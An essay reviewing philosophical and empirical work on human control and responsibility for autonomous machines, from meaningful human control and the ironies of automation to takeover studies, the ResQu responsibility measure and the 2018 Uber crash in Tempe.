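In one documented case from public administration, automation moved control from one group of people to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how large public bodies had automated decisions about student loans, benefits, taxes and speeding tickets. Officials who dealt with the public had once used their own judgement in applying the rules to each person, but computers now made many of these decisions. Discretion passed from these "street-level bureaucrats" to "system-level bureaucrats",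 the managers and computer experts who turn laws and policies into algorithms and decision trees.

The speed camera is the example closest to robotics. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can decide that a warning is enough, but a camera applies the same threshold to every driver. Someone still sets that threshold, and does so for thousands of drivers at once. Those in charge can gain control because they no longer depend on how each officer interprets the policy.

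Yet the people who configure the camera system do not gain all the control the officer lost. She could hear that a driver was rushing his child to hospital and let him go. They never meet the driver, and can only write exceptions in advance for excuses they anticipate, such as medical emergencies. The encyclopedia entry adds that the officials citizens still meet often have little power to question or change the computer's decision. So control over the rule moved up the organisation, while some of the power to depart from it in a particular case disappeared.

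The case is also of limited relevance to machines that learn. According to Matthias, the programmer can read and correct every line of a conventional program, and software that applies fixed rules to tax returns is close to that kind. Bovens and Zouridis show that automation can redistribute control when people write the rules, but not that it does so when a machine learns its own rules.

### Whether human involvement amounts to control

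A defender of the reduction view could accept nearly everything so far and call it trivial. People build machines and switch them on, so some human is involved with every machine. The Defense Science Board's phrase "to some degree" covers both a supervisor with her hand on a stop button and someone who checks a fleet once a month. Johnson and Noorman say that people won't be able to control learning machines directly. They also describe technology as the result of the accumulated decisions of engineers, financiers, lawyers, journalists and the public. If thousands of people contributed to an outcome, perhaps none of them could have secured or prevented it.

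The objection defeats the general statement that humans are always involved, but not more specific claims, so the best reply is to make those instead. Anyone who claims that control has been redistributed should name the decision, the person who makes it and what would change if she decided differently. By this standard, one can say that the designer controls how much room robots give to wheelchairs, but not that she controls how they react to a child in a cardboard costume if she never thought of the case. Johnson and Noorman similarly demand that people specify what a machine does autonomously, and in what context.

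A defender of redistribution who gives this reply can no longer say that control always goes to somebody else. Once we check the claims one at a time, some will turn out false, and she has to admit that human control over those decisions has shrunk. She can still claim that control moves to other people in many particular functions of many machines, which is informative because it could have been wrong.

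She can also point to the decision about deployment, which is more than mere involvement because it includes the power to refuse. If nobody can predict how a learning robot will behave around schoolchildren, the grocery company can keep its robots away from schools. But this power is crude because using it gives up the robot's benefits along with its risks, and a company whose rivals already deliver to schools may feel pressure to do the same. Sparrow expected armed forces to face the same pressure.

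### Responsibility as the outcome of negotiation

If control is spread across many people, someone has to decide who is responsible for what. Noorman argues in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) that the people involved decide this through negotiation that never quite ends. They negotiate what a technology should do, what responsibility means and how to assign it. She calls the resulting habits and rules responsibility practices. New engineers, for instance, learn their duties from manuals, codes of ethics and their colleagues' expectations, and a manager may reprimand them if they fall short.

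Her main example is the arrival of unmanned aircraft in the US armed forces. She and Johnson write in their Technology and Society article that pilots had to learn new skills, commanders developed new strategies, and the forces wrote new procedures and changed how they made decisions. The older understanding of who was responsible for what no longer fitted, and the aircraft's engineering didn't settle the question, so people inside the forces had to work out a new understanding. People outside the forces also took part, through the public argument over the ethics of drone warfare.

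The practices can change who has control, as well as who takes the blame. Johnson and Noorman describe soldiers who press a button to deploy a drone. The soldiers are under orders about when to press it and when not to, and training and military culture reinforce those orders. Their equipment can make it easier or harder to do what they are supposed to do. Someone who gives a soldier the duty to watch an aircraft therefore has a reason to give her a display that shows its condition. A carmaker that builds in a recorder makes it easier to find out after a crash whether the person or the machine was at fault.

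Johnson and Noorman want negotiations over responsibility to start early because design decisions can rule out some of the options. When Google began testing its autonomous car on public roads, an argument about law and liability quickly followed in California and Nevada. By then engineers had made many decisions about how the car should behave, with little influence from earlier discussions of responsibility.

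Deborah Johnson is optimistic about how such negotiations will end. According to Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*, she thinks experience suggests that liability, insurance and public criticism will make people take responsibility for their robots.

### When the stronger party negotiates

Companies and armed forces usually have more lawyers, more information and more influence over the rules than a remote assistant or an injured pedestrian. If responsibility is whatever the parties negotiate, the stronger party may negotiate its way out of it. Noorman's account would then accurately describe how a company escaped responsibility but give no one grounds to object, because how people do assign responsibility doesn't show how they ought to.

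Evidence for this worry long predates delivery robots. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. One is the problem of many hands. Another is that people accept bugs as inevitable in large programs, and a third is that they blame the computer when something goes wrong. The fourth is that companies claim to own their software while disclaiming responsibility for how it performs, often in the licence that the customer has to accept. In that case the stronger party has written the terms, and little negotiation has taken place.

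Johnson and Noorman can reply that some human must always be responsible, so a company can't shift responsibility onto the machine. But this doesn't settle which human should be responsible, so a company could still blame its most junior employee.

A better reply draws on their claim that an operator who has to monitor a drone "must be in a position to exercise responsibility", which for them includes being continuously aware of the aircraft's status and able to understand it. People can apply this standard to a practice from outside, whatever the parties agreed. Suppose the grocery company's contract makes its remote assistant responsible for every collision. She can't prevent a collision with a pedestrian, so the contract doesn't meet the standard even though she signed it. Noorman's description also helps, because it shows that people decided on the contract and could rewrite it.

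Nissenbaum's answer is to separate accountability from liability. She uses "liability" to mean the search for someone to blame and to pay compensation, and once that person is found, everyone else may escape responsibility. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the harm. The company would then gain much less by blaming its assistant, because it would still have to explain why it put its robots on that pavement, and the designer would still have to explain the braking rule. This practice is fairer, but a powerful company has a strong incentive to resist it, so someone with enough power would have to insist on it.

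## The case that control does not depend on direct intervention

Defenders of both the reduction and redistribution views look for a person who could have steered, stopped, configured or withheld the machine. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues instead that control depends on whether the machine's behaviour responds to human reasons. On this account, humans can control a machine without watching it, and steering it does not guarantee control.

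Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to work out what "meaningful human control" requires. Governments and campaigners had adopted the phrase in the debate about autonomous weapons, but designers and policymakers had no detailed theory of it. Putting a person in the loop was not enough, because her whole job might be to press a button whenever a light came on.

### Tracking and tracing

The account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is her own. A man with agoraphobia may agree that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to, so his behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons. A brainwashed person's behaviour does respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de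 Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and turn these two requirements into conditions on the people and the machine together.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition for control "tracking": the whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Similarly, a system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

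Tracking also depends on what people know about the machine. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew unaware of it. No machine is perfectly reliable, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold her to account for those effects. Tracing helps to find someone to blame after an accident, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mainly want someone to be able and motivated to prevent the accident.

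### Meeting one condition without the other

The on-call delivery robot meets the tracking condition if it slows down near pedestrians and gives wheelchairs room, as the company and the city have reason to want, and if it would adapt when those reasons changed, such as by taking another route when the city closes a street for a market. It meets the tracing condition if someone, such as the grocery company's head of operations, knows what the robots can't do and accepts that she is accountable for them.

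Suppose the robot's software has learned to recognise people by the movement of their legs. It stops for everyone in the tests, since they are all walking, but on the street it fails to slow down for a man in a wheelchair. The engineer in charge could have discovered this flaw with a simple test, and she accepts responsibility for it. The tracing condition is therefore met, but the tracking condition is not, because the robot was responding to the wrong feature, as the wolf program did.

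Suppose the robots behave as everyone would wish on almost every trip, but very low sun can blind their cameras. The engineers know this and assume the company will answer for when and where the robots run. The company accepts that responsibility but believes the cameras work in any light. The robots may be reliable enough to meet the tracking condition, yet nobody who understands their limits expects to answer for their use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do. They agree that this split produces a responsibility gap, but they attribute the gap to a lack of training and experience, which people can remedy, whereas Matthias attributed the gap he described to the unpredictability of machines that learn.

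A machine can also meet both conditions and behave terribly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under her control. Yet the weapon seems not to track her reasons, since it could not have attacked lawfully even if she had wanted it to. The best explanation is that the commander and the weapon together track her reasons, because she would not have launched it if she had cared about the law. In this account, as in the redistribution view, much of the control therefore comes from the decision to deploy the machine.

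People can also exercise control by choosing where a machine operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane.

### How a more autonomous machine can be under more control

A remote driver whose video arrives a second late may want to stop for a toddler, but at walking pace her robot travels more than a metre before she sees him. A robot that detects the toddler itself and brakes at once does what she wants more reliably than one she steers. If tracking comes in degrees, and someone can answer for each robot, the self-driving one is under more human control in this respect.

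This conclusion may not hold beyond the comparison it rests on. The child in the cardboard costume, for example, would probably be safer with the steered robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions but do not claim that they are sufficient, so a robot could meet both and still lack something that control requires.

In *The Control Paradox* (2020), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people sometimes have to give up control to gain it. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, quote his claim that people who want more control over things like traffic safety must cede control to software, because software controls cars better than they do. According to the Living Library, a website that describes the book, he extends the idea to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to improve democratic government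 and many then feel they have no power.

Specifying what each person controls resolves much of the paradox. A passenger who lets software drive gives up control of the steering but can gain control over whether she arrives safely. This is risky because she gains only if the software drives better than she would, which she may have no way to check, and she can't easily take back the steering if it doesn't.

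Van de Poel and Sand see the same pattern on a larger scale. New technology has given people more control over nature but has also created risks they can hardly control, such as climate change. Engineers could try to control the climate directly, but this might create further uncontrollable risks, and so on without end. They conclude only that more control isn't always better, not that people should stop seeking it.

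### People and machines acting together

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), Sven Nyholm also denies that autonomous machines escape human control, but he argues from the kind of agent a machine is. He grants that an automated car is a limited kind of agent, since it pursues goals, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But other people set its goals, and it can't defend its actions or take criticism. He compares the car to a child who rakes leaves because a parent told him to. The child does most of the work, but the parent started the activity, supervises it and would step in if it went wrong. Nyholm therefore says they are acting together, with the parent in charge. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we hold the adult responsible even if the child carries the gun.

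Nyholm applies this to two crashes in 2016. In February a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May a man died when his Tesla, in Autopilot mode, hit a truck that its sensors had not detected. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each answer can be right, depending on who is in charge. The engineers are mainly responsible if they monitor the car and update it to drive as they think it should, and the person in the car is mainly responsible if she is supervising and would take over when needed.

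He finds it harder to say who is most responsible when a private owner chooses the destination and the manufacturer keeps adjusting how the car drives. He leaves this open but lists questions to ask, which the table applies to the on-call delivery robot.

| Question | Answer for the on-call robot |
|---|---|
| Who supervises it? | The remote assistant, on request only; the designer, through software updates |
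| Who can start or stop it? | The company, which can also withdraw the whole fleet |
| Whose preferences does its driving follow? | Mostly the designer's, within the company's speed cap |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | Pedestrians during the trip; the company and the designer from its records afterwards |
| Who broadly understands how it works? | The designer's engineers |

Nyholm's questions are more useful for showing how control is divided than for finding one person in charge, because the answers include several parties. He also assumes supervision. In his version of the Tesla case, he stipulates that the person in the car is watching and would take over, which Matthias doubts that people can do. Nyholm is more convincing when he argues that unpredictability alone doesn't remove responsibility, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a random algorithm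 is responsible for the harm it does.

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts that people supervise these machines but denies that people and machines act together. Philosophers of action generally agree that people act together only if they share an intention. Two friends on a walk share one, unlike two strangers who happen to be walking side by side. A self-driving car can take a passenger home by navigating to an address, without sharing her intention to get there.

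Köhler thinks a robot is an instrument, best compared to a working animal. A handler can control a police dog without choosing each of its steps. People who breed and train police dogs must make sure handlers can control them, and must warn buyers about the risks. The handler must keep the dog from harming bystanders. Designers have more control over a robot's behaviour than breeders have over a dog's, so Köhler holds designers to stricter duties. His version assumes less about what goes on inside a machine, and people who hold the redistribution view can adopt it without weakening their case.

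### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition refers to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and these people often disagree. The customer wants her shopping quickly, the company wants cheap deliveries, and a woman with a pushchair wants the pavement clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody can settle in general whose reasons a system should track. They would require automated cars to obey the traffic rules that public authorities set, and sometimes unwritten conventions between road users, but possibly not one driver's peculiar reading of either. They admit that people can therefore accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it.

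*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scale that helps engineers list the people involved. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio devised it to arrange reasons by their distance from the machine's actions. A driver's reason to brake now is "proximal", while society's values and norms are "distal". Calvert and his colleagues have since added the automated vehicle and its surroundings to the scale. The scale makes regulators and designers harder to overlook, but a reason's distance from the machine doesn't show how much weight it deserves.

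The distinction also helps identify failures that appear only across many actions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a software assistant that manages an academic's calendar. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she is committed to mentoring. Delivery robots could fail in the same way. One robot waiting a few seconds on a dropped kerb does nothing wrong, but if hundreds do so every day, wheelchair users will keep finding the kerb blocked. Watching one trip at a time wouldn't reveal this. Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to set out her purposes, limits and values before the machine starts, inspect the pattern of its actions afterwards, and revise her instructions.

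Baum and colleagues also address a problem that the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raised. He argues that a system under meaningful human control must track good reasons, not merely whatever motivates its owner. But if a good reason is a reason for everybody, a machine that follows it isn't following anyone in particular, and we can't use tracking to identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that a person's role makes certain reasons hers. An academic, for example, has a duty to mentor her students because she is their supervisor. They accept that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

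The limit matters for bystanders. The woman with the pushchair has no role in running the robots, so her interest in a clear pavement counts only as part of the company's or the city's duties. Those duties may protect her very well, but they don't give her control. The claim that the robot is under human control is therefore incomplete until we specify whose reasons it follows and what happens when those reasons conflict with other people's.

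### A machine that nobody can stop

Neither tracking nor tracing requires that someone be able to stop the machine. Van de Poel and Sand explain that Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control requires that a person could have acted otherwise or brought about a different result. Guidance control requires only that the action came from her own reason-responsive process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on guidance control, so a machine that nobody can stop could in principle count as controlled. That seems right for an airbag, because its engineers' reasons for making it inflate won't change in the fraction of a second it takes to do so.

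People's reasons can change during a longer task. Suppose a water main bursts during a delivery robot's hour-long trip, and the city needs the pavements clear. If nobody can contact the robot and it carries on, it no longer responds to human reasons and fails the tracking condition. To meet the condition, it would need a way to receive the news and act on it, which amounts to a way for people to stop it. The longer a machine acts and the more its surroundings can change, the closer the tracking condition comes to requiring that people can intervene.

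A critic could object that a machine can follow someone's reasons without being under her control. A devoted parent may do what is good for a child, and adapt as the child's needs change, but the child doesn't control the parent. A robot that always did what we had good reason to want, and ignored our orders whenever we were wrong, would resemble that parent. Tracing partly answers this objection because it requires a person who is able and motivated to prevent harm, and preventing harm requires some power over the machine. But she could have used all of that power before the robot set out.

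People also have a practical reason to keep an off switch. They can be wrong about whether a machine tracks their reasons, as the wolf program shows, and being able to stop it limits the damage while they find out. Nyholm considers it imperative to build machines that people can control and can update or at least stop, and he says his account covers only such machines. He accepts that if people lost control of one, there could be a genuine responsibility gap.

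### Finding one person among thousands

Thousands of people may contribute to a delivery robot, including those who make its cameras, label its training images and draw its maps. Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the robot can do, but with so many contributors, none of them may have that understanding.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the person in control to understand every part of the system. In their example, airline pilots rely on automatic systems to avoid collisions, and on engineers, inspectors and mechanics they may never meet. They argue that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand, personally or through others, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, and that its designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. If the pilot has done his part and the system still prevents him from avoiding a collision, responsibility may lie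 with people further up the chain.

Van de Poel and Sand propose a similar standard for managers. The director of a bus company is responsible for passengers' safety even though she can't prevent a storm or a terrorist attack. She needs to know a workable way to keep them safe, such as hiring qualified drivers and inspecting vehicles. She also needs to be able to monitor it and step in under normal circumstances. A director of the grocery company could meet this standard without reading any code, provided she sees the test results and can withdraw the robots. The standard would be harder to meet if the robots kept learning after the tests.

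Van de Poel and Sand also discuss people who each claim that their own contribution made no difference. In their example, three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two portions are enough to poison it. Each can truthfully say that the other two would have poisoned the lake anyway. Van de Poel and Sand think all three are responsible, and suggest that it may be enough for responsibility that a person's action would have made a difference in at least one possible scenario. The same would apply to three safety reviewers who all approve a dangerous robot when two approvals are enough. Van de Poel and Sand concede that this test may be too weak. For a robot with thousands of contributors it surely is, because almost any of them could have made a difference in some imaginable scenario. The test prevents people from escaping responsibility by pointing to the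 other contributors, but it doesn't identify the one person that tracing requires.

Engineers have tried to measure how well a system meets the condition. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that he and his colleagues published in 2024. It divides the system into the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, estimates how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control, and produces a score. A company could use it to find weaknesses in its arrangements. But an overall score would be misleading if it added one person's knowledge to another's sense of responsibility, since in the low-sun example the engineers had the knowledge and the company had the sense of responsibility.

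If nobody qualifies, a company can try to create the position. Van de Poel and Sand argue that people can take responsibility for something before they control it, if they can reasonably expect to gain that control. In their example, a resident with no say over speed limits decides to make her neighbourhood's traffic safer, then organises her neighbours or stands for the city council. Someone at the grocery company could likewise take responsibility for pedestrians' safety, then demand the designer's test data and the authority to halt a release. Van de Poel and Sand add that she must accept this responsibility voluntarily. Putting her name on a form would give her a task, but not yet a moral responsibility or the means to carry it out.

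## Whether the person left supervising still has control

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it often stays on to supervise. On the redistribution view, she has exchanged direct control for supervisory control. The objection is that she may not have supervisory control in practice. The grocery company's supervisor can stop any of her eight robots, but only if she is watching the right one and reacts in time. If she can rarely do both, the company has given her a duty without the control that should go with it.

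The objection is strongest in emergencies. A supervisor with ten minutes to direct a robot around a closed street has real control over its route, even if she has almost none over its braking.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mainly on industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including rare emergencies that nobody planned for. Designers also ask the operator to check that the automatic system is working properly, although they installed it because it does the job better than the operator can.

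An operator's skill fades with disuse. Someone who controls a process by hand learns how it responds and can correct it with a few well-timed adjustments. After months of only monitoring it, she may be a beginner again, and she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would never get that practice.

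Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A person who has only been watching may also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge mentioned operators who arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but operators don't have that long in an emergency.

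Making a machine more reliable can weaken its supervisor's skills. A supervisor who has to rescue a delivery robot every day gets plenty of practice, but one whose robot needs rescuing once a year may face her first real emergency after a year without any. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Airlines have pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators because they seldom meet one in flight, and any employer could preserve a supervisor's skills in a similar way. But this training uses up some of the money that automation was supposed to save.

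### Experiments on taking over

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on what happens as machines take on more of a task. More automation improved performance while the machine worked and, less clearly, reduced people's workload. When the machine failed, people who had been relying on more automation did worse, and they also had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation moved beyond helping people analyse information and began choosing actions for them. If so, a screen that highlights pedestrians should leave a supervisor more ready to take over than software that decides when to cross the road.

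Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed how far this applies to complex workplaces. In a 2020 article, they reported that the expected trade-off did not appear in an experiment with licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested their claim. Even if the nuclear result stands, it gives little reason to think most supervisors would avoid the trade-off, because reactor operators train regularly for failures, as Bainbridge recommended, whereas the grocery company might give its supervisor an afternoon of training.

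In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automated cars. The average takeover time was a little under three seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to nearly twenty. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration. In three seconds, a car at 45 mph travels about 60 metres. Takeover time measures only how soon the driver acts, and she may take the wheel before she understands what is wrong.

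A car can signal that it needs help only if it has detected the problem. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied failures that come without a warning in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h by itself, and the participants could only steer. On each run they had to overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road, and at some point the automation steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him. The car would hit him unless the driver intervened.

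Each participant drove four runs with each of two steering arrangements. With shared steering, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel constantly, so the driver could feel and continuously correct the automation's steering. With handed-over steering, only one of them steered at a time. The driver took over by turning the wheel with more than a small amount of force, and the automation gradually took back control once she had eased off for a second.

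With shared steering, drivers reacted faster to the failure and never needed to pull as hard. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision, which is how soon the car would have hit the motorcyclist if both had carried on as they were. The difference in reaction time was large (1.33 standard deviations), but the researchers detected reactions differently in each arrangement. A driver already holding the wheel against the automation may register as reacting almost at once. The advantage in time to collision, which doesn't have this problem, was smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation. Shared steering did not make the car's path measurably smoother or reduce the conflict between the driver's force and the automation's.

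The participants also rated their experience after each run. George and colleagues had expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. So a supervisor's feeling of control is poor evidence that she has it. Drivers felt responsible under both arrangements, with no significant difference between the two, perhaps because the researchers had told them beforehand that the automation might fail and they would need to step in.

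This warning limits what the study can show about Bainbridge's argument. The participants drove for only about a quarter of an hour and met a failure on every automated run, so they had good reason to stay alert. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the sample was small and came mostly from one university. Still, the experiment supports a modest version of the redistribution view, in which designers can decide how much control a supervisor has by choosing whether she stays physically involved, even if her formal duty is the same either way.

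### Measuring the supervisor's contribution

If a person's authority on paper is a bad guide to her control, it would help to measure what she really contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to what happens, whether or not she deserves blame. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the automation took in, concluded and selected. In the simplest case it is

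Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the outcome and Y is the automation's advice. H is Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with two possible values, one of which has probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left about the outcome for someone who has seen the advice. Douer and Meyer assume that nothing else disturbs the system, so whatever uncertainty is left must come from the human. A score of 0 means that the automation's information completely settles the outcome, and a score of 1 means that it makes no difference.

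Suppose a delivery robot stops at each side street and advises its remote assistant either to let it cross or to hold it back. Each piece of advice is equally common, and the assistant has the final decision. Before we see the advice, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is 1. If she departs from the advice 5% of the time, whichever way it goes, the uncertainty left after we have seen it is

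−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

and her score is 0.29. If she departs 1% of the time, it is about 0.08. The score is higher than the rate of departures because rare departures are hard to predict, and entropy measures unpredictability. The same formula gives some stranger results at the extremes.

| How often the assistant departs from the advice | Her score |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 |
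| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| Once in 10,000 times | 0.0015 |
| Never | 0 |
| Always | 0 |

An assistant who ignores the robot and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, while one who always does the opposite of the robot's advice scores zero, because anyone who has seen the advice can predict what she will do.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and that a human can always overrule. They assumed a perfectly rational human who knows how good the machine is. Her score then depends mostly on how well she can tell targets from other objects compared with the machine. If the machine is more than twice as good, her score falls below 0.2, and if it is more than three times as good, her score is close to zero, because she does best to follow the machine almost every time. A human who weighs the costs of mistakes very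 differently from the designers relies less on the machine's advice, and her score can rise to between 0.4 and 0.5 even when the machine is three times as good.

The score was the same whether the weapon waited for the supervisor's approval or fired unless she stopped it. But the model doesn't account for time, and a human who has two seconds to stop a weapon is plainly worse off than one whose approval it must wait for. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that she has much effect on what happens.

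That conclusion is sound, but a low score doesn't show that she lacks control. Douer and Meyer say authority affects the score, since someone with no power to act can't influence the outcome. But the human in their weapon example has a complete veto and can still score close to zero. This is because the score measures how much she changed the outcome on average, while control is a power she may have without using it.

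The score also doesn't measure why she agrees. Suppose two remote assistants always follow the robot's advice, but one studies the camera picture each time and finds the advice sensible, while the other presses "approve" without looking. Both score zero, but only the first would have stopped the robot if it had been about to cross in front of a bus. To tell them apart, the company would have to test them with some bad advice. The score is also an average, so an assistant who overrules the robot once in 10,000 crossings, and saves a child's life by doing so, scores only 0.0015.

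A second study shows how differently a supervisor's colleagues may judge her. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. These alerts are correct 99.975% of the time, but about once a month a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk, and the wash ruins the milk. The operators thought they would be right about 90% of the time if they judged unaided whether a container was empty.

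An operator who doubts an alert can leave the control room for a quarter of an hour to climb up to the container and look inside. If the container is empty, the delay costs the factory 750 shekels on average. Washing a container that holds milk costs 5,040 shekels, but even when the operator suspects a false alert, the chance that it is false is only about 0.2%, so the expected loss from obeying it is about 11 shekels. The operator should therefore always obey, which makes his score zero.

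The researchers then told five members of staff about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and about 2,000 litres of milk went to waste. The control-room operator thought the man in the case bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, quality manager, finance chief and production worker held him highly responsible. Some of them said he should have consulted his shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier.

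Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, and the one who excused the operator had the same job. The critics also had a point, because the calculation gave the operator only two choices and he could easily have made a telephone call instead. But with about 144 alerts a day across the factory, and doubts about one in ten of them, he would have had to make some 14 calls a day to catch one false alert a month. The four colleagues were judging a single alert that they knew was false, whereas he had to choose a policy for all of them.

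### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. A safety driver sat at the wheel, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents but doesn't assign legal fault.

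| Time before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Is driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 seconds | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
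| 1.5 seconds | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Predicts a collision and holds back hard braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control as she steers | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

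The software detected Herzberg early but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they often encountered people crossing in such places, and the company trained them for it.

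Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there, so they made it wait one second whenever it detected an emergency that needed hard braking. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. If the danger was still there afterwards, the car would brake hard only when this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

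The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber had chosen this arrangement and Volvo had made it possible, because the two companies considered the systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real odds were probably somewhat worse.

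The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Uber's rules forbade phones and required drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the software first detected her, and nothing blocked the driver's view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

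Uber's managers had made such inattention more likely. Each test car used to carry two people, one to watch the road and the other to log unusual events. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make logging easier, so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Uber also had a camera pointing at the driver but seldom checked the footage. Uber had caught 18 drivers using their phones in the previous year, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this driver's footage before the crash.

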